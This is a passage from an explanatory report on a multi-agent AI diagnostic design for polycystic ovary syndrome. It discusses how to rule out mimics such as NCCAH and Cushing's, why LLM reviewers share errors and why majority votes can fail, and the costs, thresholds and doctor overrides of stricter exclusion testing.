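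The confidence measure can also miss a change in diagnosis, because it compares the model's confidence in its original diagnosis with its confidence in whichever diagnosis it ranks highest after the edit. If a model is 90% sure of PCOS before an edit and 90% sure of NCCAH afterwards, the gap is zero. You et al. partly correct for this by also measuring how different the two diagnoses are.

This kind of editing could help an exclusion step find gaps in its fixed list. An agent could add an invented high cortisol result to the 27-year-old's record and see whether PCOS still comes first. If it does not, a real cortisol result could change the diagnosis, and a doctor can decide whether her symptoms justify the test.

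The agents share the first reader's error when it comes from something they all rely on. In You and colleagues' system, every specialist reads the same case text, so none of them can recover a unit missing from that text. The judge must also choose from the three diagnoses on the original list, so it cannot choose NCCAH if NCCAH is not among them, however much the agents discuss the case.

Using different models helps somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a strong model from another developer raised the share to 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by the strong model, so the model's strength may have mattered more than the fact that it was different.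 A cheaper outside model did no better than the original one.

Adding more models and taking a vote can lower accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Zhu and colleagues found that many medical panels also scored lower than a single model when that model was already strong.

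An exclusion step should therefore let a single reader hold up the diagnosis, rather than require a majority vote. If one reader out of three notices the prednisone, that should be enough. This rule causes more false alarms. If each reader wrongly objects to the diagnosis in 5% of patients, independently of the others, at least one will wrongly object in 14%.

A second reader is most useful if it works from the laboratory's original report, uses a different model and has not seen the first verdict. In an earlier pilot by Song, reviewers who could see previous conclusions agreed with them. For numerical results, the second reader can be ordinary code that compares the value in the structured record with the laboratory's data and returns "not assessed" if they differ.

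### What stricter exclusion costs

Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates have no 17-hydroxyprogesterone result and 12 of those 300 have NCCAH. Blocking confirmation for these candidates leads to 300 more blood tests. With the earlier figures of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the tests would find about 11 of the 12 cases and give about 14 false positives. That is roughly 28 blood tests for each extra case found, which seems reasonable for a disease that can endanger a newborn.

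The block would affect many women at first. If each of the three routine tests is missing from 15% of records, independently of the others, 39% of candidates lack at least one. Doctors who see the same warning this often may start to dismiss it without reading it.

False alarms would also be common. At the best cut-offs in Nakhleh and colleagues' study, only 36% of women with a raised result on the older test had NCCAH, compared with 50% on the newer test. The others had a stimulation test lasting at least an hour, which showed that they didn't have the disease.

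The threshold determines how many women go through this. The data come mostly from children, so they are only a rough guide to adults:

- In *Timing of 17-hydroxyprogesterone measurement during the standard-dose Synacthen test in pediatric patients*, the usual cut-off of 2 ng/mL caught 27 of 29 cases and raised 38 false alarms among 121 other patients. A cut-off of 3.78 would have caught 26 cases with only seven false alarms.
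- In *Genotype-refined 17OHP cut-offs diagnosing nonclassical CAH due to 21OH deficiency in children*, lowering the cut-off from 170 to 118 ng/dL caught the one remaining case out of 32, at the cost of about 12 more false alarms among 171 other children.

Both studies chose their best cut-offs using the same patients they tested them on, so these trade-offs probably look better than they would in a new clinic.

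*Approach to the Patient* (Joham, Tay and colleagues, 2025) gives an average cycle of 60 days for women who do not ovulate. A woman who visits her doctor at a random point in such a cycle would wait about a month for her next period, and so for a valid sample. Her doctor can treat her symptoms in the meantime, but should take the blood for her androgen tests before prescribing the pill, because the pill lowers testosterone.

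Some women might never get a confirmed diagnosis, for example because they need steroids permanently or live where no laboratory offers the test. A genetic test could help women on steroids, which do not affect it, but it costs more and is harder to get. The design therefore needs an override that lets a doctor diagnose PCOS with one mimic still "not assessed". The report should name the doctor who used the override and show which mimic was not assessed, so that a later doctor can order the test.

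### Testing for rare mimics only on suspicion

Requiring a test for every possible mimic would make these costs much worse. Take the earlier invented clinic, where ten of 1,000 candidates have Cushing's syndrome and doctors suspect it in 70% of those women and 5% of the others. If the cortisol test catches every case and has a specificity of 95%, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Women tested | Cases found | False alarms |
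|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone | 1,000 | 10 | About 50 |
| Test on suspicion | About 57 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Testing on suspicion avoids more than 940 tests and nearly all the false alarms, but it misses three women. The argument for it gets stronger as the disease gets rarer. If only one woman in 1,000 had Cushing's, testing everyone would still produce about 50 false alarms to find a single case.

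This policy works only if the disease causes signs that PCOS usually does not, and if someone has looked for them. Cushing's may cause these signs, such as easy bruising or wide purple stretch marks. But doctors cannot distinguish NCCAH from PCOS by examining the patient, so Joham and colleagues recommend measuring 17-hydroxyprogesterone. If suspicion of NCCAH is no better than chance, testing the 5% of women who seem most likely to have it would find about two of 40 cases.

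Experts have disagreed about whether to rule out the other two routine mimics, thyroid disease and high prolactin. According to *Polycystic ovary syndrome and thyroid disorder*, the consensus workshop that produced the Rotterdam criteria for PCOS saw limited value in excluding them because few women with PCOS have them. Later publications recommended thyroid tests because thyroid disease is common among women with menstrual problems. Testing everyone for both conditions seems better, since the tests are cheap, the conditions are treatable and irregular periods may be the only sign.

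For mimics like Cushing's, the software should require a record of an examination for signs of the condition instead of a cortisol result. If the 27-year-old's doctor finds signs of Cushing's, the software adds it to the list of mimics that block confirmation. If there is no record that anyone looked for them, the software prompts for an examination. If the doctor looked and found none, the PCOS diagnosis can be confirmed, and the report should state that she has not had a cortisol test and give the date of the examination.
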